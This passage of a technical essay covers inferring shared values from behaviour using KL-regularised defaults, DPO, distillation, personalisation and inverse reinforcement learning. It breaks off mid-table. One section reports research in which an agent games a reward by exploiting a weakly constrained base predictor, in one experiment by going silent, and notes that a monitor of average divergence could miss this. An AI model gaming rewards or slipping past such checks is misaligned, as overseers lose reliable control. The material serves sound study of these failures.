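Language-model developers have combined a default and a reward in this way for years. In a late stage of training, a model gets a reward for answers that people like and a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that the penalty is essential because a model that only maximises reward collapses into repeating whatever scores highest. If it were rewarded for cheerfulness, it would give the same maximally cheerful answer every time. With the penalty, training approximates a Bayesian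 update, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that shifts it. The prior already contains grammar, facts and much about how people write.

If the default is treated as a prior and the inferred reward as evidence, the reward does not have to repeat what the default already contains. The population's odds of helping rather than going to a concert are 29.4 to 1. The concert-goer's inferred rewards multiply these odds by 0.68, which gives exactly her own odds, 20.1 to 1. Her inferred reward of 0 for helping then means only that her record gives no reason to revise the population's high rate of helping.

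Direct preference optimisation (DPO) explicitly ties the reward to the reference model. The implicit reward of an answer is β · log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model and β plays the role of λ. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another. The first answer's implicit reward is then 0.14 higher, which in DPO's model of human choice means people would prefer it 53% of the time. This result is the same whether the reference model gave these answers a probability of one in ten or one in a billion, so a high probability under the reference model adds nothing to an answer's implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that a policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward, so here too no information is lost when the reference model and the reward are kept together.

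People who evaluate trained models do not always have the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a workaround that sets π_ref to 1 and scores an answer by the trained model's probability alone. This amounts to using a uniform default, so the score again includes everything the reference model contributed, including grammar and good manners.

DPO has an advantage over the helping example because its rewards come from people's comparisons of answers. If raters prefer honest answers and some comparisons pair an honest answer with a dishonest one, a fully trained model's implicit reward will include honesty, even if the reference model was nearly always honest. Honesty depends on the reference model alone only if no comparison tests it. An analyst who sees only a population's behaviour has no such comparisons, so a value that everyone shares can appear only in the default.

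The Bayesian reading suits a program meant to produce a range of plausible texts, but it is less convincing for an agent that has to act. If one action is clearly best, the agent has little reason to sometimes take others just because people do. A designer who wants variety or caution could put them into the reward instead. But this assumes that the designer can write down everything people want, and the default is attractive because nobody can do that.

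### Moving a reward to another default

Developers do sometimes separate an implicit reward from its reference model, with good results. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model on human preferences and recorded how its probabilities changed. They then trained a larger model to change its own probabilities in the same direction. The larger model's target is

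π_strong ∝ π_ref,strong · (π_weak/π_ref,weak)^(1/γ),

where γ sets how closely it stays to its own reference model. In a test with a known reward, the models had to write summaries between 20 and 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, learned this from one with 1.5 billion about as well as it did from the reward itself. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the method raised the win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 39.7% to 49.6%.

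*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea token by token. It trains a small teacher with reinforcement learning, then uses the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's new probability for a token to its old one as a reward for a larger student. According to *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026), the student collects this reward on text it generates, while a KL penalty keeps it near its own starting point. The student can learn from the teacher without matching its token choices increasingly often.

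Both methods replace the old reference model with another capable language model, which supplies its own grammar and knowledge. Similarly, the concert-goer's inferred rewards can be used in another town whose residents help as much as she does, but in a town where people help less often, her program would help less often too. The inferred reward can therefore be used safely with a new default only if that default also contains the shared value, and the inferred reward does not show whether it does.

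### Personalisation by difference from other people

Programs that learn to write like a particular user come closest to a population-fitted default in practice. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, first train a base model on the texts of many users and then adapt a copy to one person who was not among them. Their method, CoPe, scores each possible next token by

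log π_user − α · log π_base

and picks the highest-scoring one. With α = 1, this would be the inferred reward with a population-fitted default and λ = 1.

Bu and colleagues tested CoPe on the 100 users with the longest histories, in five tasks such as writing reviews, headlines and abstracts. They measured ROUGE-L, which rises as the generated text shares more words, in the same order, with what the user wrote. CoPe scored 10.57% higher on average than the base model and 5.67% higher than an earlier method that adapts a model to the user without comparing it with a base model. Part of the gain came from extra training, but the comparison helped by itself, raising the score in abstract writing from 0.218 to 0.232.

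The choice of base model also mattered. On headlines, the worst base was a model that had not been trained on other users' texts. Bu and colleagues suspect that a base model familiar with the task helps to filter out features that are not personal. Such filtering is an advantage of a population-fitted default here, because the aim is to find what distinguishes one writer from the rest.

CoPe also has two safeguards that keep most of what users share. The first is a small α, 0.3 for short texts and 0.1 for long ones, so 70 to 90% of the common habits and values stay in the score. The second is a shortlist of tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the top choice under the user's own model. If the same rule chose the concert-goer's evenings with α = 1 and no shortlist, it would always pick the concert. Either safeguard alone would make it pick helping. An α of 0.3 puts helping 1.99 points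 ahead of the concert, and the shortlist excludes concerts because she goes to them only a twentieth as often as she helps.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, describe in words how a user differs from other users. For each of eight past reviews by the user, their program finds other people who reviewed the same product, sorts them into five groups by their texts, and takes a typical member of each group except the user's own. A language model describes how the user's review differs from these four in style, emotional tone and content. The program then summarises the differences together with the user's original reviews, which Qiu and colleagues include to retain preferences the differences cannot capture. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) makes a similar comparison using numerical representations of the texts, and also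 keeps the user's own representation alongside the differences.

Qiu and colleagues' method narrowly beat six others on every measure when tested on Amazon reviews of films, music and books. For books, its score for overlap in single words was 0.332, compared with 0.327 for the best alternative and 0.271 without any personalisation. The gain over no personalisation was larger for users whose reviews were far from the average. A method based on differences should produce this pattern, but so should other kinds of personalisation, since a generic review already suits typical users.

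All of these scores measure how closely a program imitates a user. Keeping the default and the reward together is enough for imitation, so the results provide little evidence about a program that is supposed to do better than the person it serves.

### Keeping the default and lowering λ

At λ = 1 the concert-goer spends 6% of her evenings on things she values less than helping. The natural way to build an assistant that makes fewer such mistakes is to keep the population's default and lower λ, which gives reward more weight. The table shows the effect of lowering λ when the assistant uses her inferred rewards. The last column shows how often she would help under her true rewards and the uniform default from which her behaviour actually started.

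| λ | Help | Concert | Museum | Help, with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 6.7% | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 86.3% | 13.4% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 39.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% | over 99.9% |

At λ = 0.25 the program should help nearly always, but it helps less often than she does. By her true rewards, an evening is worth 3.59 to her instead of 3.79, so the assistant meant to improve on her behaviour does worse than a copy of it. As λ approaches zero, the program goes to a concert every evening.

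The logarithm of the odds of helping rather than going to a concert is

3.38 − 0.38/λ.

The first number comes from the default and stays the same at every λ, while the second comes from her inferred rewards and grows as λ falls. In Bayesian terms, lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 counts the evidence about her personal tastes four times and the prior once. The concert overtakes helping when λ falls below 0.11. If everyone valued helping at 40 instead of 4, this would happen at about 0.01, so a stronger shared value is still outweighed, but only at a lower λ. Similarly, at Cicero's low λ, the human anchor affects little except choices between actions of nearly equal value.

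Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, studied the same adjustment in language models. They start from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising the reward log(π_teacher/π_ref) with a KL penalty towards π_ref. If the reward and the penalty have equal weight, π_ref can be any model at all, because it cancels out. If the reward has weight w, the best student satisfies, up to a constant,

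log π = log π_teacher + (w − 1) · (log π_teacher − log π_ref).

The weight w corresponds to 1/λ. When w is above 1, the student goes past the teacher in the direction from the reference model to the teacher, and the choice of reference model starts to matter.

Going past the teacher can work well. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn copies of one model into specialists, then taught the original model from all of them, with the original also serving as the reference model. With w above 1, the student outperformed every specialist on average scores across four mathematics benchmarks and across three programming benchmarks. When the teacher was a larger model than the student, they tried both the student's starting point and the teacher from before reinforcement learning as the reference model. The earlier version of the teacher gave a more accurate reward and better results.

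The subtraction is therefore safe to amplify when the reference is the teacher's starting behaviour, which developers can arrange by saving a copy of the model before training it. A default fitted to a population is more like an average of many trained specialists. If all of them had learned mathematics, the direction from that average to any one specialist would contain that specialist's quirks but none of the mathematics they shared.

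*DreOPD* (2026) applies the method to flow-matching models, a type of generator often used for images. It points out that a reference model close to the teacher gives only a weak signal, so it deliberately uses a worse one. In the concert-goer example, the closest equivalent would be a weakened population default, which would leave part of the shared reward and part of the habit in the result.

A low λ also magnifies errors. *REOPD* (2026) warns that scaling up all the rewards equally can amplify extreme peaks. Suppose the population goes bowling on one evening in a thousand, but the concert-goer's short record happens to suggest a rate of three in a thousand. Bowling then has an inferred reward of 1.10, the highest of all. At λ = 0.25 the program takes her bowling on about 7% of evenings, and that share approaches 100% as λ approaches zero.

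### When the default is only a prediction

So far the default has been a short list of known probabilities, but a realistic default is a predictive model, which also has to extrapolate to what people would do in situations its data do not cover. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine whether a KL penalty towards such a model can stop a capable agent from behaving badly. They assume the agent's reward is imperfect, so that a near-maximal score is likely to mean a bad outcome. An inferred reward that leaves out helping is imperfect in this sense.

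Their base policy, ξ, is an idealised Bayesian predictor that has watched trusted people act. It considers every computable hypothesis about their behaviour and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before and now occurs. For any target value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that scores above v and satisfies

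KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x))] / log 2.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, and ξ(x) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The small constant d covers the code for a search. The KL divergence is a total over the agent's remaining lifetime, and the score is what the agent can expect if ξ's predictions about the world are right.

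For each hypothesis about the trusted people, the proof constructs a variant in which they behave as the hypothesis predicts until E happens and pursue the reward from then on. The variant needs only a slightly longer program, so its weight in the predictor is only somewhat smaller. Since E has never happened, no data count against the variant. An agent that starts pursuing the reward after E is therefore doing something to which the predictor assigns some probability, even if the trusted people would never do it.

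More training data barely helps, because as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The helping example can show how small the penalty may be. If the default treats every evening separately, going to a concert every night costs 3.45 units of KL divergence each time, or about 1,260 a year. Now suppose that the default is a predictor that takes past evenings into account and gives one chance in a thousand to her being someone who goes to a concert every night. The program then pays at most 6.9 in total, however many years it continues, because the predictor soon comes to expect concerts. At 0.38 an evening, the inferred reward covers this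 cost in 19 evenings, even at λ = 1. (This could not happen if the analyst had inferred her rewards with the same predictor, since the two would then reproduce her behaviour again.)

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, but it could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per conversation. With 10 nats, the agent could always do something that Mixtral would do in about one in 22,000 conversations.

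The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides have been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicts more silence, so the agent used most of its budget at the start. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral to the agent 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% with a budget of 20. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, but the average departure per token was smaller, so a designer who monitors only that average could miss the silence.

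This supports part of the argument. The agent exploited a simple pattern that the predictor did not readily rule out. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their ideal predictor is unrealistic and that both Mixtral and the agent's training were too weak to show the full failure.

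As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the program asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the plausible hypotheses include the true account of the trusted people, staying close to this predictor is at least as strict a requirement as staying close to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

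Even a perfect version would not protect helping. It would stop a program from doing things the trusted people would never do, but everyone in this population sometimes goes to a concert. With a low enough λ, a program without a reward for helping would still choose the concert night after night. The default can stand in for the missing reward as long as the program acts as the concert-goer does, in situations like those in her record, but a program meant to choose better than she does needs the reward itself.

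## What behaviour can and cannot separate

The concert-goer helps on 93.6% of evenings, and her record looks the same whether she does so from habit or because she values it. More data of the same kind cannot settle the matter. The reason shows up when the objective in the choice model is written out for a habit h:

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ h) = Σ π(a) · [r(a) + λ · log h(a)] − λ · Σ π(a) · log π(a).

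The last term depends only on how she spreads her choices. The reward and the habit appear only in the square brackets, added together. If an analyst multiplies the habit by exp(c(a)/λ) and subtracts c(a) from every person's reward, the sum in the brackets stays the same, and so does everyone's behaviour. This works for any c. (Rescaling the new habit so that its probabilities add up to one shifts the sum equally for every action. When choices have later consequences, the analyst has to add this shift back to the reward, because it can differ between situations.)

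With λ = 1, all of these explanations fit the concert-goer's choices exactly:

| | Habit: help, concert, museum | Reward: help, concert, museum |
|---|---|---|
| She values helping | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 4, 1, 0 |
| She is indifferent to helping | 96.5%, 1.8%, 1.8% | 0, 1, 0 |
| She dislikes helping | 99.93%, 0.03%, 0.03% | −4, 1, 0 |

The same substitution works for the museum-goers, so observing more people does not separate the explanations either. Yet a program designed to do the best for her should help every evening if the first explanation is true, and go to a concert every evening if either of the other two is true.

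### Any reward fits some planner

The choice model assumes a particular way that habit and reward combine. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and tries to recover the planner and the reward function from it.

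The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy's total reward falls short of the best possible. For any program, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

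Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They prove that three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero for everything.
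- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three contain almost nothing more. All behaviour is habit in the first and value in the second, so we can't decide between those two by preferring the simpler explanation.

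The choice model excludes the third explanation because it requires λ to be positive. But Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely changes an explanation's complexity. So for any sensible account of what someone wants, there is another about as simple in which they want the opposite and are very bad at getting it.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to record the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

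Observing the person in more environments may not help either, because the planner can be any rule. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable, which observation cannot supply. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some such assumptions. The claim that a population's default is only habit would also be a normative assumption, and the analyst would have to defend it on grounds other than observed behaviour.

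### When the model is slightly wrong

An approximate default would be good enough if small errors in it caused only small errors in the reward. Researchers disagree about how far this condition holds.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an analyst who assumes a behavioural model f when people really follow g. They call f ε-robust to g if a reward R₁ under f and a reward R₂ under g are at most ε apart whenever they give the same policy. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g produces, and that any two rewards giving the same policy under f are at most ε apart. The distance ignores differences between rewards that cannot affect how they rank policies. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if their rankings are exact opposites.

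For the concert-goer, f starts from the population-fitted default and g from the uniform habit. Her true rewards of 4, 1 and 0 produce the same behaviour under g as the inferred rewards of 0, 0.38 and −0.62 do under f. The distance between the two sets of rewards is 0.56, and it would be 0.69 with a shared value of −4 for helping. The population-fitted default is therefore not robust in this sense when ε is small.

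Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in a behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In their longer article, they identify two parts of the model where this happens: the discount factor (the weight on future rewards) and the model of what each action leads to. When the behavioural model is exactly right, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is much milder. Under the two standard models of noisy choice, any reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies correctly in the original environment, but may not in a new one. Both models give equally good actions equal probabilities, so neither allows for habit.

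*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It does prove that, when actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, and whose inferred reward is still badly wrong. But the proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the analyst happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues think such a mismatch is unlikely in practice.

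Their main theorem says that the squared error in the reward is, on average over datasets, at most

(2/c) · KL(real behaviour ‖ predicted behaviour),

where the KL divergence is an average over the situations the person visits. The theorem has two conditions. Only one reward may fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c. The second condition has to hold for both the real behaviour and the model.

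Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated navigators who underestimated randomness or cared too little about the future. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and inferred the position of the landing pad from the flights. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model of the pilot shifted from near-perfect flying towards how people really flew.

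This result does not extend to a population-fitted default. In the earlier choice between helping and not helping, everyone has a reward of 4 for helping and helps 98.2% of the time. A model that starts from the population-fitted default predicts that someone with this reward would help 99.97% of the time. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted behaviour is only 0.054, yet the inferred reward for helping is 0, an error of 4.

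The theorem still holds in this example, but c is tiny. For a choice between two actions, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of helping. When p is 99.97%, the curvature is about 0.0003, and the bound allows an error of up to 18. The guarantee is weakest for values that people act on almost every time.

The theorem also measures the model's error at the true reward, which the analyst does not know. As before, the model's predictions are perfect at the inferred reward.

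Skalse and Abate also point out that two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite ways, and that there is usually more than one best-fitting reward. They object that Hong and colleagues leave the curvature condition mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, although many of the biases they simulated satisfy it.

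### What different environments add

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom remains when an analyst observes one person in one environment. Their model amounts to a uniform default with a known λ, and the analyst also knows the policy, the discount factor γ and the probability T(s′|s, a) that action a leads from situation s to s′. For any choice of a value v(s) for each situation, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour and gives those values:

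r(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · v(s′).

One number per situation is therefore free. A second environment can remove this freedom if the reward function is the same but actions have different consequences, or people discount the future differently. Each environment then has its own version of the formula, and both must give the same reward. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

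w(s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Σ T̃(s′|s, a) · w̃(s′)

can hold for every situation and action only when w or w̃ is constant. (The tildes mark the second environment.) The two policies then determine the reward up to a single constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. The coefficients of the equation form a matrix with two columns for each situation and one row for each combination of situation and action. With n situations, the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1 (that is, 2n − 1 linearly independent columns). All 100 random examples with 18 situations and five actions met the condition. A grid of 100 squares on which moves sometimes went astray also met it, both when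 the two environments differed only in how often moves went astray and when they differed only in the discount factor.

This kind of variation can distinguish means from ends. Suppose ambulance volunteers must take a first-aid course in one town but not in another. If people take the course only where it is required, they presumably want the ambulance work and not the course.

Observing people in two environments does not distinguish habit from value, however. Neither paper considers an unknown default, but the formula for the objective shows that if people bring the same habit h to both environments, the sum r(s, a) + λ · log h(a|s) takes the place of the reward. The theorems then identify only that sum. People who volunteer in both towns may do so because they value the work or because they grew up doing it.

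Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of people or environments can identify the reward if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what people do. Adding 10 to every reward on wet days changes nobody's behaviour, because people's actions don't affect the weather. Even so, any reward that fits the observed environments gives the best policy in a new one if watching someone there would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four people in different wind patterns was enough to meet this condition for other patterns, although the reward remained unidentified.

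If we know only the sum of reward and habit, we can predict what people will do in a new environment as long as they keep the habit, but we can't tell what they would be better off doing.

Assuming a particular form for the reward can also help. In a model of a firm's investment, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, which let them recover the weights exactly even though the firm's productivity changed on its own. An analyst who knew of something that affected the reward but not the habit could also use it to separate the two.

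### Changing the stakes

The amount at stake might do this. Suppose that every reward r(a) grows to k · r(a), while the habit and λ stay the same. The choice formula then gives, for any two actions,

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(h(a)/h(b)) + k · (r(a) − r(b))/λ.

Plotted against k, the log-odds form a straight line. Its slope is the difference in reward divided by λ, and its intercept, the value at k = 0, is the difference in habit. The explanations of the concert-goer's behaviour that agree at ordinary stakes disagree at all others:

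| | Helps at half stakes | Helps at ordinary stakes | Helps at double stakes | Slope, help against museum | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values helping | 73.6% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 4 | 0 |
| She is indifferent to helping | 95.4% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 0 | 4 |
| She dislikes helping | 99.3% | 93.6% | 10.7% | −4 | 8 |

If her rewards are 4, 1 and 0, the slope for helping against the museum is 4 regardless of her habit. The earlier habit of 60%, 20% and 20% would only raise the line by 1.10. An analyst who knows that the stakes have risen, but not by how much, can still tell which activity she prefers from the direction in which her choices shift.

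Paying people to help does not show whether they were already helping from habit or because they cared. A payment worth b raises the log-odds of helping by b/λ in either case. We can work out λ from that increase, but not how much of the original tendency to help came from reward and how much from habit.

The analyst has to scale the value in question, and one way to do this is to vary the probability that the action succeeds. Suppose a woman knows that her help will reach the neighbour only with probability q. Helping takes the same effort whatever q is, so q scales only the value of the result. With the earlier values of 6 for the result and −2 for the effort, and λ = 1, the log-odds of helping rise by 6 as q goes from 0 to 1. The −2 stays constant, so it is part of the intercept, along with the habit. This assumes that she weights the result by exactly q.

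### How the test can fail

The test depends on the habit staying fixed, but habits can adapt to the stakes. Suppose the concert-goer lives with each level of stakes until her choices there become her new habit, and then chooses again. The log-odds of helping against the museum are now 8k instead of 4k. They still form a straight line through zero, so the analyst cannot tell from the data that the slope is twice what it should be. Under rational inattention, a person's default should also depend on the stakes she expects. The safest comparison therefore uses only people's first choices after an unexpected change in stakes.

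People may also think harder when more is at stake, which lowers λ. If λ halves whenever the stakes double, someone with no habit either way could have log-odds of helping of 1, 4 and 16 at half, ordinary and double stakes. A line through the points for ordinary and double stakes has a slope of 12 and an intercept of −8, which looks like a strong habit of not helping. Measuring behaviour at half stakes as well exposes the error, because the three points do not lie on a line.

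The test also fails if the analyst fits a new population default at each level of stakes. The default then absorbs everyone's common response to the change in stakes, so that response cancels out again. The concert-goer's inferred preference for helping over the museum is 0.28, 0.62 and 1.43 at the three levels, no matter how much everyone values helping.

The analyst can avoid this by fitting the default once, at ordinary stakes, and keeping it. The inferred preferences are then −1.38, 0.62 and 4.62, and the slope is 4 again. Any fixed default gives the same slope, since the default affects only the intercept.

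Higher stakes also make the odds harder to estimate in practice, because they produce fewer of the rare choices that an analyst needs. When the stakes double, the concert-goer visits the museum about once in 3,000 evenings, or once in eight years.

### Where the data could come from

Laboratory experiments come closest to the ideal test because the experimenter controls the payoffs. Lai and Gershman could repeat their task with pictures and keys at several rates of pay and see whether the preference for the usual key stays in the intercept. This would be a good check on the method, but it would reveal only values that the experimenters had built into the task.

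The savings experiment in Afghanistan is closer to a real use. Blumenstock and his colleagues varied whether employees joined automatically, and also offered some of them a bonus on their savings. A 50% bonus makes each dollar saved worth 1.5 times as much, so k rises from 1 to 1.5 for the financial part of the reward. Because assignment was random, the groups probably had similar habits at the start. The comparison assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount. This would fail for someone who wants to save a fixed sum, because the bonus lets them reach it by saving less.

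To study helping, an analyst might use the records of an emergency service whose volunteers can accept or decline calls. If dispatchers grade the calls by urgency, the analyst can see how much the odds of accepting rise with the grade. But urgent calls may also demand more effort and bring more social pressure, and part of the rise would then reflect those differences. The grades also do not measure how many times more is at stake in an urgent call than in a minor one. The analyst would have to get that number from outside the behavioural record, perhaps from the volunteers' own judgements.

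## Methods for recovering the shared reward

The record of accepted calls does not include volunteers' own judgements of how much an emergency matters. To recover a shared reward, an analyst needs either extra evidence, such as these judgements, or an assumption to take its place. Researchers have developed several methods that could help, but they designed them for other purposes, such as training robots, explaining how people recognise social rules and measuring how many employees want a pension. No published test of these methods uses a default fitted to a population.

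### Learning the shared reward as a separate term

If an analyst already knows what each person individually wants, the rest of their behaviour can reveal what they have in common. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to robots in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. A programmer can fairly easily write a reward for taking out the rubbish, but it is much harder to write one for everything else people expect of a household robot, such as handling fragile things with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. Glazer and colleagues therefore split the reward for each task t into a known task reward r̄ₜ and an unknown "common-sense reward" f, which is the same for every task, and learn f from expert demonstrations.

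The method trains a policy for each task to act like the expert, and a discriminator to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is

D = exp(f + r̄ₜ) / (exp(f + r̄ₜ) + πₜ),

where πₜ is the probability of the action under the policy. The program goes through the tasks in turn. For each one it adjusts f to make the discriminator more accurate, then trains the policy on r̄ₜ + f. (The policy's training gives f little weight until the policy makes progress on the task, because f starts out random.) Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so D is one half. For a one-off choice this means that

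f = log πₜ − r̄ₜ,

so f is whatever the known reward does not explain in the expert's log-probabilities.

Glazer and colleagues tested the method on Meta-world, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They designed two common-sense rewards, one for moving the gripper at a target speed and one for keeping the overall size of the arm's commands at a target value. They ran each experiment with five random starting points.

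When the demonstrations came from one task with one target position, the method produced a robot that moved like the expert. But a new robot trained from scratch with the learned reward did not reach the right speed, even on the same task and target. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.18.

Demonstrations of the same task with five target positions gave a better reward. New robots trained with it reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed on that task with new targets, but only 20 to 50% on other tasks. Even the 50% result may reflect little benefit from the learned reward, because a robot with no common-sense reward reached 40% on Glazer and colleagues' final test task.

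The learned reward carried over to an unseen task only when the demonstrations came from six different tasks, with five targets each:

| Reward used in training | Speed (target 0.8) | Success at the task | Command size (target 3) | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
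| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Whole reward learned, with no split | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned rewards now correlated with the true ones at 0.88 and 0.81. The version in the last row did much worse, even though it also had demonstrations of the test task.

Using a variety of tasks helps because a single task has many incidental regularities that f could fit, but it does not separate shared values from shared habits. The experts in these tests were programs trained on the true reward, so they had no shared habits. If a stiff joint had slowed all of them down, f would have included a preference for moving slowly.

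The same problem would arise in Diplomacy, where each player's individual reward is mostly known because it is the score. In the earlier example, people return a neighbour's help 80% of the time, although attacking would add 3 points to their score. If they choose with λ = 0.1, the method would value returning the help at 16.9 points more than attacking, apart from its effect on the score. Cicero's designers could use this to estimate the loyalty that the explicit objective leaves out, but the estimate would also include habit. It also depends heavily on λ, and would be only 4.4 points with λ = 0.01.

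For most human behaviour, nobody knows the individual rewards in advance. Rewards inferred from a population-fitted default can't replace them, even though they preserve the differences between people. Subtracting these inferred rewards, λ · log(πᵢ/π₀), from λ · log πᵢ leaves λ · log π₀, so the "shared reward" would just be the scaled logarithm of the default, including all the population's habits.

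Newer methods that split a reward do not necessarily isolate what tasks have in common. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) trains a discriminator on many tasks so that a robot can learn a new one from a few demonstrations. A second reward guides the robot back towards situations that the expert visits. The robots succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best alternative for each task. But part of what the tasks share cancels out here too, because the discriminator's training uses other tasks' actions as examples of what does not belong to the current task. If experts take an action equally often in every task, it serves as both an example and a counterexample, and an ideal discriminator would score it at most one half.

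### Norms as shared constraints

People can often tell when others are following a rule and not just doing what they like. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, give the example of a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray across the room to return it. A rule seems a more likely explanation than a personal enjoyment of returning trays. Tan and Ong model this as Bayesian inference in which each person has their own desires, but a norm, if it exists, affects everyone in the same setting. Observations of different people therefore all count as evidence about the norm.

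Suppose the visitor initially gives a norm a 50% chance, and that people return their trays 80% of the time if there is a norm and 30% if there isn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each returned tray multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.8/0.3, so after three people return theirs, the probability of a norm is 95%. If a fourth person leaves a tray behind, it falls to 84%. If an onlooker then tells that person off, which is 20 times as likely with a norm as without one, it rises to 99%.

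The first three observations would look the same if everyone returned trays from habit or liked returning them. The model treats the behaviour as evidence of a norm because it assumes that, without a norm, people's desires are independent. The scolding is more informative, since people rarely object when someone breaks a habit. But it does not show that people value the result, because they may enforce a rule that none of them likes.

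Tan and Ong compared their model with the judgements of 200 people in the United States. Participants read about someone who leaves a tray in a restaurant, or drops crumpled paper in the street, while another person watches. One group estimated how likely each action would be with and without a norm or a desire, and another inferred the norm and the desires from the actions. Tan and Ong used the first group's answers to predict the second group's.

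| Model | Correlation with judgements, trays | Correlation with judgements, litter |
|---|---|---|
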